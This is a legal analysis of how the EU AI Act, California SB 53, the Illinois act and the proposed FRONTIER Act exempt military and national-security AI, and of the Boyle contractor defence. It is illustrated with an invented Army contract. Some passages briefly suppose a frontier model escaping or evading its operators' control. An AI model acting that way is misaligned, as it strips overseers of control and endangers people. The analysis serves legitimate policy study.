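Official guidance does not settle the question. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices discuss Article 2(3) in terms of systems, as expected, because the prohibitions concern systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more useful. They list ways of placing a model on the market, including access through a cloud service, delivery of a physical copy and copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. The last of these is how a model might reach a closed military network. None of these examples depends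 on who the customer is, which favours the view that supplying a defence customer can trigger the duties. However, the guidelines are not binding and require a case-by-case assessment.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice cannot settle the matter either, because a code cannot create a duty that the Act excludes or remove one that it imposes. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show how they meet Articles 53 and 55. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, describes such codes in its recitals as having limited legal effect.

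### A model built only for a defence ministry

The case for continuing duties is weakest when a developer trains a model only for a defence ministry and never offers it to anyone else in the EU. No public release has triggered the duties, so they apply only if delivery to the ministry counts as placing the model on the market.

The Act defines placing a model on the market as its first supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company that trains a model for payment is engaged in a commercial activity, and the Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes installation on a customer's own servers. On that reading, the developer owes the full set of duties even if no civilian uses the model. The opposite reading is that one confidential delivery to a state is not supply on a market. Article 2(3)'s protection of national security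 powers also has more force in this case, because the AI Office would be examining a model that exists only for national defence.

The answer may also depend on how the parties organise the work:

- **The ministry trains its own model.** It supplies the model to nobody. The European Commission nevertheless counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. Surveillance of residents would meet that test, but it is also the kind of activity for which a government would invoke national security.
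- **A company trains the model on the ministry's behalf.** Where one body orders a model from another and then places it on the market, the Commission treats the body that ordered it as the provider. A ministry that keeps the model to itself never takes that second step, so there may be no provider for the AI Office to regulate.
- **The ministry's contractor retrains a commercial model.** The contractor can become the provider of a new model if the changes are significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining took more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The original developer keeps its duties for the original model.
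- **A foreign developer supplies a foreign integrator, which builds a system for a European army.** The Commission normally considers the model to be on the EU market once the finished system is. If that system is outside the Act because it is purely military, it is unclear whether its delivery can still have this effect.

A long trial might also postpone the duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a ministry and its supplier could disagree with the AI Office about when a prototype has reached the market.

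Purely military models are thus the only ones for which the exclusion might remove all of the EU's safety duties for frontier models. Such models are probably rare for now, because training a frontier model from scratch is very expensive and a developer that already has a commercial model will usually find it cheaper to adapt that one.

### An army's system in the hands of border police

The exclusion ends when someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily. Suppose an army guards its bases with a company's software, which detects people moving across open ground in drone video. If the army lends the software to the border police in 2028 to find people crossing the frontier at night, the exclusion does not cover that use.

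| Use of the drone software | Position under the Act | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| The army guards a base | Outside | Nobody |
| Border police borrow it to find people crossing | Inside, from the first such use | The border police |
| The company markets it to armies and police from the start | Inside, except for the armies' own military use | The company as provider, and the police as users |
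| An intelligence service hires the company to watch a suspected terrorist network | Outside | Nobody |
| Frontex, the EU's border agency, uses it in its operations | Inside | Frontex, along with whoever counts as provider |

The border police have to check that the software complies with the Act before they start using it. Annex III of the Act lists AI that detects people for border control as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The police would then be responsible for risk management, the quality of the training data, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

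This is difficult for an agency that did not build the software and may never have seen its training data. The 2026 amendments to the Act help somewhat by requiring the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. An original provider that refuses can face a fine.

A defence supplier may be able to avoid the duty to help in two ways. It can state in its documentation that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, because the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified this. It might also argue that it was never a "provider" under the Act, because the Act did not cover its sale to the army. The border police should not be able to deploy the software lawfully if they can't get the information they need, but someone would have to notice if they deployed it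 anyway.

Critics think that checking a military AI system when it is reused for civilian purposes is too late. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi, who argues that by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developer collected the data or what assumptions it built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military systems keep changing and would need continuous monitoring.

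Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that military AI is governed, because defence procurement, certification and operational standards are effectively mandatory. This rebuts the claim that nobody tests these systems, but it does not show that the tests cover what civilian law requires. A military certificate may establish that drone software works in bad weather, while border police using the same software would also need to know whether it wrongly flags farm workers.

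There is also little tracking of where military AI ends up. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, supports an €18 million project on AI that can work with little data and a €13.5 million project on automated responses to cyber incidents. Companies involved in both also develop dual-use AI. Besliu found no EU institution with authority to follow such systems after the projects end, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund's role stops at research and development. A system could therefore move from one of these projects into police use unnoticed, but the article does not document a case, and one of the companies, Hensoldt, says that it has not deployed the products in question for civilian purposes.

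### Lighter rules for police and migration authorities

Once the Act applies to the drone software, its new users still face looser rules than a private company would. Verfassungsblog describes the Act's requirements as very basic and lists several exceptions for law enforcement.

The most important exception is the derogation from conformity assessment in Article 46. A national regulator can let a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. The permission is temporary, and the assessment has to continue. In an urgent case, police can use the system without permission and ask for it during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, the police must stop immediately and discard the results. When this derogation applies, Article 27(3) may excuse users from telling the regulator the results of their fundamental rights assessment.

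Providers normally register high-risk systems in a public EU database. For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, Article 49(4) moves the entries to a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, so a journalist could not use the database to find out whether the border police had registered the army's software. These entries also omit the description of what data the system uses and how it works.

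The Act forbids police to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, except to search for particular victims, prevent specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even in these cases, police generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. These limits do not apply to an intelligence agency that uses the same technology for national security, so a government has a reason to classify a borderline operation as security work.

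The 2026 amendments also divided supervision of these systems. The AI Office alone now supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which could include a finished product that a frontier developer sells to police. National authorities still supervise both the police as users and certain systems that police and border agencies provide themselves.

### When the duties begin

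Many of the rules for police and border AI are not yet in effect. The European Union postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's scope, including Article 2(3), and most prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
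| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including policing and border control |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and users. It does not formally cover conformity assessment and registration, but those provisions have little practical effect in the meantime because they depend on the classification. A border force that borrows an army's system in late 2026 must comply with the Act's prohibitions and data protection law, but it does not yet have to complete a conformity assessment.

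The 2030 deadline for public authorities could delay compliance further. High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 normally come under the new rules only when someone significantly changes their design, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. Border police who take over an army system in 2028 might claim this extra time by arguing that the army was already using it. They are probably not entitled to it, because the software was not a high-risk system while the army had it and the police became its provider only when they changed its purpose. The amended text does not address the point directly.

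### The Council of Europe convention and South Korea's Act

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence altogether. It also lets governments choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but only on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

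Verfassungsblog finds even this exception hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's founding human rights treaty, contains no general exclusion for national security. The older treaty still binds governments that use the new exception, so someone whom an intelligence agency wrongly targeted with AI could still bring a human rights claim. However, the AI convention places no direct duties on developers, so it cannot replace the model testing or security rules that a company might avoid under EU law.

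South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes artificial intelligence that is developed and used solely for national defence or national security, and a presidential decree specifies what qualifies. Because the exclusion refers to "artificial intelligence", it avoids the EU Act's uncertainty about whether models are excluded as well as systems, and a purely military model can be excluded. But the Korean exclusion appears to be narrower for commercial models, because it requires AI to be developed solely for those purposes. A frontier model that a company trained for the general public does not meet that condition, even if the Korean army later becomes a customer.

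## Federal contract exemptions in US frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 lets a federal contract override parts of the law. A federal agency and a developer can therefore partly set the limits of the exemption when they negotiate a contract, whereas EU legislators set the limits of the military exclusion in the statute. Illinois copied most of SB 53 in 2026 but left this provision out.

### The contract-conflict clause

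Under section 5(d) of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), the act gives way to a frontier developer's contract with a federal body "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with that contract.

Some of this wording is narrow. "To the extent" means that if a contract conflicts with one duty, the developer's other duties still apply. The act does not define "strictly conflicts", but the natural meaning is that the developer cannot obey both the law and the contract. A contract that merely makes compliance slower or more expensive would not be enough. Under section 5(b), courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a narrow reading of any exception.

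The contract must also be between the agency and the developer. If Palantir or a cloud provider holds the federal contract and the developer has only a private agreement with that company, the clause does not exempt the developer. A developer can therefore get more relief from SB 53 by selling to the government directly. Even a contract signed by a developer's public-sector subsidiary might not qualify, because the act counts affiliates when measuring a developer's revenue but does not mention them in section 5(d).

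The clause is otherwise very broad. It applies even if the conflicting contract term protects no secret and serves no security purpose, and regardless of whether the agency or the developer proposed the term. The developer does not have to tell California that it is relying on the clause, and no state official has to agree that a conflict exists. If the contract is confidential, the state may never learn that a duty has lapsed.

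### Lawful federal activity

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes foreseeable risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion affects much of the act, because developers must manage catastrophic risks under their frameworks and summarise their assessments of those risks in transparency reports.

If a military cyber unit lawfully uses a frontier model to shut down an enemy's power grid, the developer does not have to assess the risk that its model will contribute to the damage. If the model escapes its operators' control during the operation and disables hospitals in a neutral country, the case is harder to classify. The operation was lawful, but the damage came from a malfunction, and the act specifically covers the danger of a model evading its user's control. The better reading is that the developer must still assess this risk, though a developer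 could argue otherwise and the act provides no test. Theft of the model by foreign spies is easier to classify, because it is not an activity of the federal government and so the exemption does not apply.

Under SB 53, a developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it results in death or bodily injury. These two duties do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so the federal exclusion does not remove them, but the injury requirement makes them narrow. If someone steals a frontier model from a classified data centre, the developer does not have to report the theft under these provisions unless it results in death or injury. A California Legislature committee analysis from September 2025 lists the injury requirement among several changes that legislators made to address opposition to the bill.

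### Whether a Pentagon prototype counts as deployment

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means letting an outside party use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

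The exclusion depends on the primary purpose of the access, whatever the parties call the contract, and the model itself must be what is being developed or evaluated. Commerce Department staff who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release fit the exclusion well. A Pentagon prototype agreement might also look like an evaluation, because one reason to buy a prototype is to find out whether it works. An Army team that spends three months measuring the model's accuracy on classified maps might qualify. An agreement to build a planning tool on top of the model probably does not, because its main aim is a new product. The exclusion should also end once staff mainly use the model for real work, but "primary" is vague enough that a developer could present a long trial with many users as an evaluation.

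If a trial does qualify, the developer owes no transparency report, because it has not deployed the model. The risk summaries it regularly sends to the state do not cover the trial either, because they are limited to the developer's own internal use. Its framework still applies, since that has to cover the developer's frontier models whether or not they are on sale.

### An invented Army contract

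An invented example shows how these provisions work together. Halden, a large frontier developer in California, agrees in 2027 to supply an Army biodefence laboratory with a special version of its commercial model. The contract includes four relevant terms:

- Halden retrains the model to answer questions about biological weapons and removes the filter that normally blocks them.
- The model runs on a classified network, and the Army decides which usage records Halden may see.
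- Halden may not tell anyone outside the federal government about the version's existence, abilities or failures without the Army's written consent.
- Halden's staff may discuss the project only with people who have the right security clearance.

Halden's published framework promises to block help with biological weapons in every model it supplies.

| Duty under SB 53 | Effect of the Army contract | Result |
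|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | None, because the document covers the whole company and need not mention the Army | Survives |
| Follow the framework | Halden cannot remove the filter and keep its promise | Falls for that promise only |
| Publish a transparency report | Even a short report would reveal that the version exists | Falls unless the Army consents |
| Report a critical incident to the state within 15 days | The state is outside the federal government | Falls unless the Army consents |
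| Warn an authority within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life | Halden can warn a suitable federal authority | Survives |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Halden can report on its other models but must leave this one out | Bends |
| Make no false statements about risk or compliance | The contract requires silence and does not require a false statement | Survives |
| Protect whistleblowers | Staff lose the route to the state's Attorney General for secret information but keep other routes | Bends |

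Whether the Army version needs a new transparency report depends on Halden's own decision. Under SB 53, a retrained model needs a new report only if it is "substantially modified", and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides this. If Halden classifies the Army version as a minor variant under its own test, it does not have to publish a report and does not need the contract clause.

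If the version does need a report, a confidentiality term that covered only technical details could have let Halden publish a redacted one without any strict conflict with SB 53. The act lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect US national security or to comply with federal law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. Because the Army forbade any mention of the version, the public gets no information about it. In either case, California would not automatically see the missing text, since the act does not require developers to send the state an unredacted copy.

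The incident report is easier to reconcile with secrecy. It needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, and it is exempt from the state's public records law. An agency that wanted to preserve the reporting duty could allow confidential reports to California, perhaps after a security review.

A contract can also prevent incident reporting without conflicting with the law. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. If the Army withholds the records that would reveal one, Halden may never discover it and so never have a duty to report it. SB 53 offers a partial solution, but only for incidents Halden knows about. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if that rule doesn't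 require reports to California. Halden could then report classified incidents to a federal body that is allowed to read the reports.

The Army contract weakens whistleblower protection less than it weakens the duties to report to the state. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The Army's terms bar them from sharing secret information with the Attorney General, but a cleared employee can still take it to a cleared federal official. Halden cannot punish an employee for doing so, because nothing in the contract requires it to. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of SB 53. According to the same committee analysis, legislators removed contractors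 from the protection in 2025, so a specialist whom Halden hires through another firm would not have it.

### Exceptions written into a developer's framework

Halden could have avoided the conflict over the biological weapons filter by writing a different framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write, but it sets no minimum level of safety. If the framework had allowed Halden to adjust safeguards for government customers, removing the filter would have complied with it, and Halden would not have needed section 5(d).

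The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. A framework that left out government models entirely would probably not comply, but one that described a looser approach for them probably would, because the act mostly requires the developer to explain what it does.

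If Halden wrote an exception into its framework, it would have to publish and justify the change, so journalists and other customers could object. If it relies on the contract clause instead, it can leave the framework unchanged and say nothing. The ban on misleading statements is a modest check, because Halden could not keep assuring the public that every model it supplies follows the framework, but a careful company could avoid that problem by not making the claim.

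The penalties are also small compared with the contracts. According to the committee analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. One maximum penalty would be 0.5% of the $200 million upper limit on Anthropic's direct deal with the Pentagon. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so.

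### Whether federal supremacy makes the clause unnecessary

The contract clause goes back to SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The clause made more sense there because SB 1047 would have restricted the release of dangerous models, so it could have stopped a federal agency from getting a product it had ordered. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write documents and follow them, which interferes much less with what an agency can buy.

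Section 5(d) of SB 53, the federal contract clause, probably does more than repeat the US Constitution, as one defence of it claims. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law superior to state law, so a state could not enforce a safety duty that federal law forbids a contractor to perform. Section 5(e) already covers this by providing that the act does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it. If federal contracts automatically had the same effect, section 5(d) would be redundant, and courts generally avoid reading a provision that way.

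The Constitution makes itself, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, but does not give contracts the same status. Congress can pass a statute that gives certain contract terms priority over state law, as it did for federal employees' health insurance, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Coventry Health Care v. Nevils* (2017). Without such a statute, an ordinary term in an AI contract has a weaker claim to override state law.

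States may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors, but they can often regulate those contractors as they do other companies. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let a state require liquor suppliers to report their shipments to military bases and label the bottles, even though this could raise the military's costs. A state requirement to report AI incidents looks fairly similar.

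State rules are more vulnerable to legal challenge when they interfere with the federal government's choice of contractor. The Supreme Court held in *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956) that a builder working on an Air Force base did not need a state licence, because federal officials had already decided the company was fit for the job. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court found that California's ban on private immigration detention was probably unconstitutional, because it would have prevented the federal government from using contractors it had chosen.

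Applied to Halden, these rules give different answers for different terms:

- **Classified information.** Federal criminal law restricts its disclosure, so Halden could refuse to send it to California even without section 5(d).
- **Confidential but unclassified information.** If only the contract forbids disclosure, a court might well uphold the state's reporting duty, as in the liquor case. Section 5(d) removes that duty.
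- **The missing filter.** The Army could argue that California was blocking a product it had ordered. California could reply that Halden made the promise voluntarily and was free to change it. The outcome is uncertain without section 5(d) and much clearer with it.

The clause therefore adds little protection for real military secrets. It matters more for ordinary commercial confidentiality and for contracts that require a developer to weaken its safeguards. Its supporters could fairly say that it avoids a constitutional lawsuit, but a clause limited to classified information would have avoided the most predictable one. When injured people sue, contractors also have defences that do not depend on SB 53.

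### Illinois without the contract clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* into law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to commission yearly independent audits begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act defines frontier models, large developers and catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, and it keeps both the exclusion for lawful federal activity and the right to redact for national security.

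The Illinois act has no contract-conflict clause. To escape an Illinois duty because of its Army contract, Halden would have to show that federal law displaces that duty. It could probably do this for classified information, but it would have a harder time with an ordinary confidentiality term. This weakens California's exemption in practice, because a company that section 5(d) excuses from reporting an incident to California may still have to report it to Illinois, and within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Halden might argue that Illinois has no authority over a model used only by a laboratory in another state. The act limits its registration rule to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in Illinois, but it doesn't limit incident reports this way.

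The act's main addition is the audits. The developer must give an independent auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and the auditor must describe any material departure from the act's framework and transparency rules. To protect national security, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. But Illinois cannot grant federal security clearances, so access to classified files would depend on the Army. If the auditor learned that Halden had broken its own rules by removing a filter, the auditor should record this, but Halden could redact the finding before the report reached the state or the public.

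The Illinois act leaves slightly more government work uncovered than SB 53 does, in two ways. Its definition of deployment also excludes access mainly for "researching" a model, so giving a model to a national laboratory that studies it without building or testing it might not count as deployment. The act limits "person" to nongovernmental bodies, so a federal agency that trains its own frontier model is not a frontier developer.

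Another Illinois bill would have given federal agreements a much larger role. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency would have counted as meeting those publication requirements. This would have applied even if the agreement did not conflict with the developer's duties, whereas in California a contract removes only the duties that conflict with it. The audit law that Illinois enacted has no such provision. It lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a private agreement with an agency is none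 of these.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. This is a fair description of the main duties but less reliable for exemptions. California and Illinois treat federal contracts differently despite using much of the same text, so the similarity of New York's law to theirs does not show how it treats those contracts.

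Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 AI act, which lawmakers changed in 2026. The act addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier models. Its original text exempted work under contracts with the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce or NASA, unless the work involved a high-risk system for employment or housing decisions. Unlike section 5(d), this exemption named the agencies and kept the law in force for employment and housing, where civilians had the most obvious interest. But it was broader in one respect, because it applied even when the contract did not conflict with the law.

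### Federal proposals

In July 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create federal safety duties for frontier developers. It has no contract-conflict clause either. Without one, an agency and a developer generally could not agree to set the act aside, because a federal agency cannot normally waive a federal statute by contract.

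| Provision | California SB 53 | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conflicting federal contract overrides the law | Yes | No | No |
| Risks from lawful federal activity | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Unredacted version of a published document | The developer keeps it | An auditor can also see it | The Commerce Department receives it |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
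| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a missing report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for each day |

The bill lets a developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations, for security or national security reasons, delay publishing the transparency report until it deploys the model without those obligations. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no later than the secret deployment. Halden would therefore have to write down its risk assessment for the Army version, and an official outside the Army would receive it. The public might never see the report if the model stayed secret, but the exemption is much smaller than California's.

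The wider definition of incidents also helps with government work. A theft from a classified network would be reportable before anyone got hurt, and so would a loss of control that caused no injury. Halden's confidentiality term would not block a report to the Commerce Department, because the department is part of the federal government. But the duty still begins only when the developer has enough information to believe that an incident has happened, so the problem of the Army's usage records remains.

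Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need regular assessments from a licensed outside organisation. The bill entitles assessors to unredacted materials and lets developers impose security measures to protect trade secrets and business information. It does not specify how assessors would get access to classified systems. Assessors would have to describe any material limit on their access, so a reader could at least learn that part of a company's work had not been reviewed.

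The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could limit the order to particular users, in principle including a military customer. The exclusion for lawful federal activity makes such an order harder to justify, because a danger that came only from the military's own lawful operations would not count as a catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have a better case if the model was evading its operators' control or its weights were about to leak.

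If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California's contract clause would probably matter much less. The act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Developers would surely argue that this covers most of SB 53 and the Illinois act, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws. The act doesn't mention whistleblower protection among these obligations, so California's whistleblower rules might survive, along with the exception in section 5(d). States could still set rules for the AI that their own agencies buy.

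Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to reword this part. Either kind of federal law would make the federal exemptions more important, because a developer excused from a federal duty could no longer face the same duty under Illinois or other state law.

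## Legal defences of government contractors against lawsuits

SB 53 leaves injured people with any tort claims they already had, but tort law has exceptions for government work. Someone harmed by a federal agency's AI model could try to sue the agency or the developer. The government has kept its immunity for policy decisions and combat, and soldiers generally cannot sue it over injuries from their service. That often leaves the developer as the only realistic defendant, and a developer that sold to the government may have defences it would lack if a private customer had used the same model. No court appears to have applied these defences to a frontier model yet, so the best guide is how courts have treated other products and services.

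### The helicopter hatch in Boyle

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that federal law could protect a helicopter manufacturer from a lawsuit over a co-pilot's death. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived when his Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea in 1983, but he could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. The Supreme Court sent the case back only to make sure that the appeals court had not decided factual questions that belonged to the jury.

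No statute gave Sikorsky this defence. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, based it on the federal government's special interest in its own purchases. If contractors had to pay for defects in designs the government ordered, they would refuse the work or raise their prices. That interest displaces state law only where the two significantly conflict. To decide when they do, Scalia borrowed from the Federal Tort Claims Act, the statute that lets people sue the government for negligence. The Act bars claims over "discretionary functions", meaning officials' policy judgments. Choosing a military design is such a judgment because it can involve trading some safety for combat effectiveness. A suit against the manufacturer would let a jury second-guess the same choice, and the government would ultimately pay through higher prices.

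A contractor therefore escapes state-law liability for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the product matched them; and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers that it knew of but the government did not.

The first two conditions limit the defence to features that a government officer considered. Scalia gave two examples of purchases that the defence does not cover. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way their hatches open. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires.

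### A commercial model and a made-to-order model

Suppose Halden, the invented developer with the Army biodefence contract, also sells its ordinary commercial model through a government cloud. A military hospital uses it to check prescriptions. The model misses a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and a patient dies. Halden's defence against a lawsuit by the family is weak because the hospital bought a finished product, like the stock helicopter. The cloud contract may specify encryption and server locations in great detail, but Halden could have met all those terms with a model that caught the interaction.

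The closest real case concerns earplugs that the US military bought from 3M and a company it had acquired. The judge in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, found too little evidence to support the contractor defence in a 2020 order covering all the claims. Mondaq's *Federal Court Says I Can't Hear You to 3M Company's Efforts* explains that 3M had no design contract with the government. The law firm Messa Law quotes the judge's finding that the design "came into existence without any input from the Army". A developer that trained its model before any agency ordered it is in much the same position.

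By contrast, suppose the contract for Halden's biodefence version lists the biological weapons questions the model must answer, and Army officials approve the test it must pass. Halden removes its filter as agreed. A laboratory employee then follows the model's instructions to make a toxin and poisons people in a nearby town. The victims argue that a careful developer would have kept the filter. State law would then require the filter that the contract obliged Halden to remove, which is the same conflict as in *Boyle*.

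| Condition | Commercial model in a government cloud | Army biodefence version |
|---|---|---|
| Precise specifications | Probably fails, because nobody in government chose the feature that caused the harm | Probably met for the missing filter |
| Conformity | Little to compare the model with | Met if the model passes the agreed test |
| Warning | Cannot rescue the defence if the first condition fails | Halden must disclose the dangers it knows about |

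Even for the Army version, Halden is protected only for the features the government approved. If thieves stole the weights because Halden had secured them badly, the missing filter would be irrelevant. A contract demand for "minimal refusal rates", a disputed phrase in US government AI contracting, may be too vague to count as a precise specification, since it leaves the developer to choose which refusals to remove. An "any lawful use" term helps the developer even less, because it settles what the government may do with the model but not how the developer must build it.

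Halden could propose the change itself and still have a defence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a stricter test that would have required a contractor that took a real part in the design to warn of the risks, point out the alternatives it knew of, and get clear authorisation to proceed. Justice Scalia thought the test would discourage contractors from helping with design. A frontier model developer can therefore draft the specification that later protects it, as long as officials approve the specification.

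Koesters and Lemons are among the few lawyers to have applied the *Boyle* test to AI, in *The Dual-Use AI Boom*. They expect much litigation because AI specifications tend to describe what a system should do without fixing its technical design. A model also conforms to a specification only with some probability. A helicopter hatch either opens outwards or it doesn't, whereas Halden's model might pass the Army's test and still give a bizarre answer a week later. A court would have to decide whether that answer was part of the approved design or a failure to conform to it.

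The Army judged its mixed-reality headset by whether soldiers accepted it, but the product description had no measure of acceptance, according to *Has the law of products liability kept up* (Skubisz-Gonzalez, 2025). Microsoft began the project, and Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the contract in April 2025. If the combination of Microsoft's hardware and Anduril's software fails in the field, it is unclear who is responsible. The same uncertainty could arise when one company trains a model and an integrator builds a military system around it.

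*Boyle* might not apply when the developer provides an AI model as a cloud service, because the case was about equipment. Installing a copy of the model on the Army's own servers looks more like supplying equipment. Courts disagree about whether the defence covers services or products without a military use, according to *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*.

### What a developer has to disclose

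The duty to warn exists because a supplier could otherwise stay silent about a danger to avoid losing the contract and still keep its legal protection.

Suppose Halden's own tests show that removing the biological filter also makes the model more willing to help with cyberattacks. Halden would have to tell the Army before officials approve the design, since the warning is meant to inform their decision. A general notice that AI models make mistakes would probably not be enough for a specific flaw Halden had measured. If Halden sold through an integrator, it would need to make sure the warning reached the government. Halden would be wise to warn again before each update, although *Boyle* concerned a fixed design and does not settle what a supplier must do when it finds a flaw after delivery.

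The *Boyle* condition covers only dangers the supplier actually knows about, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. Halden does not lose the defence by failing to discover a flaw that better testing would have revealed. This is a serious weakness for frontier models, because developers do much of the testing and their models can fail in ways that nobody anticipated. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, similarly expects tort liability in general to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

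The contractor has to warn the buyer, but nobody has to tell the public. Once the Army knows about the danger and accepts it, Halden has met this condition. The poisoned townspeople may then be unable to recover damages from Halden, because of *Boyle*, or from the Army, because its decision was a policy judgment.

### Whether judges should have created the defence

The case for *Boyle* is that a jury looking at one death is badly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable in military equipment. For example, an Army laboratory may have a good reason to want a model that discusses pathogens freely. If officials weighed the benefit against the danger, it seems wrong to punish the company that carried out their decision.

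Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the officials may not have weighed anything, since the approval could be "no more than a rubber stamp" from a procurement officer who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He also warned that the defence would reach beyond soldiers and weapons to any made-to-order product and any bystander it injured. Congress had considered but not passed bills to protect contractors, so in his view five unelected judges had legislated in its place. Clark notes in *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* that Scalia was an awkward author for the opinion, because he was the court's leading advocate of sticking to legal texts and generally distrusted judge-made federal law.

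Brennan's worry about rubber-stamp approvals applies more strongly to AI than it did to helicopters. Koesters and Lemons observe that an AI contractor usually knows more than the government about how its product fails. The stricter test the court rejected would suit frontier models better, because it would require evidence that officials had understood the danger and the alternatives. The argument for respecting official decisions also doesn't justify leaving an injured bystander without compensation.

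### Following instructions: Yearsley and GEO Group

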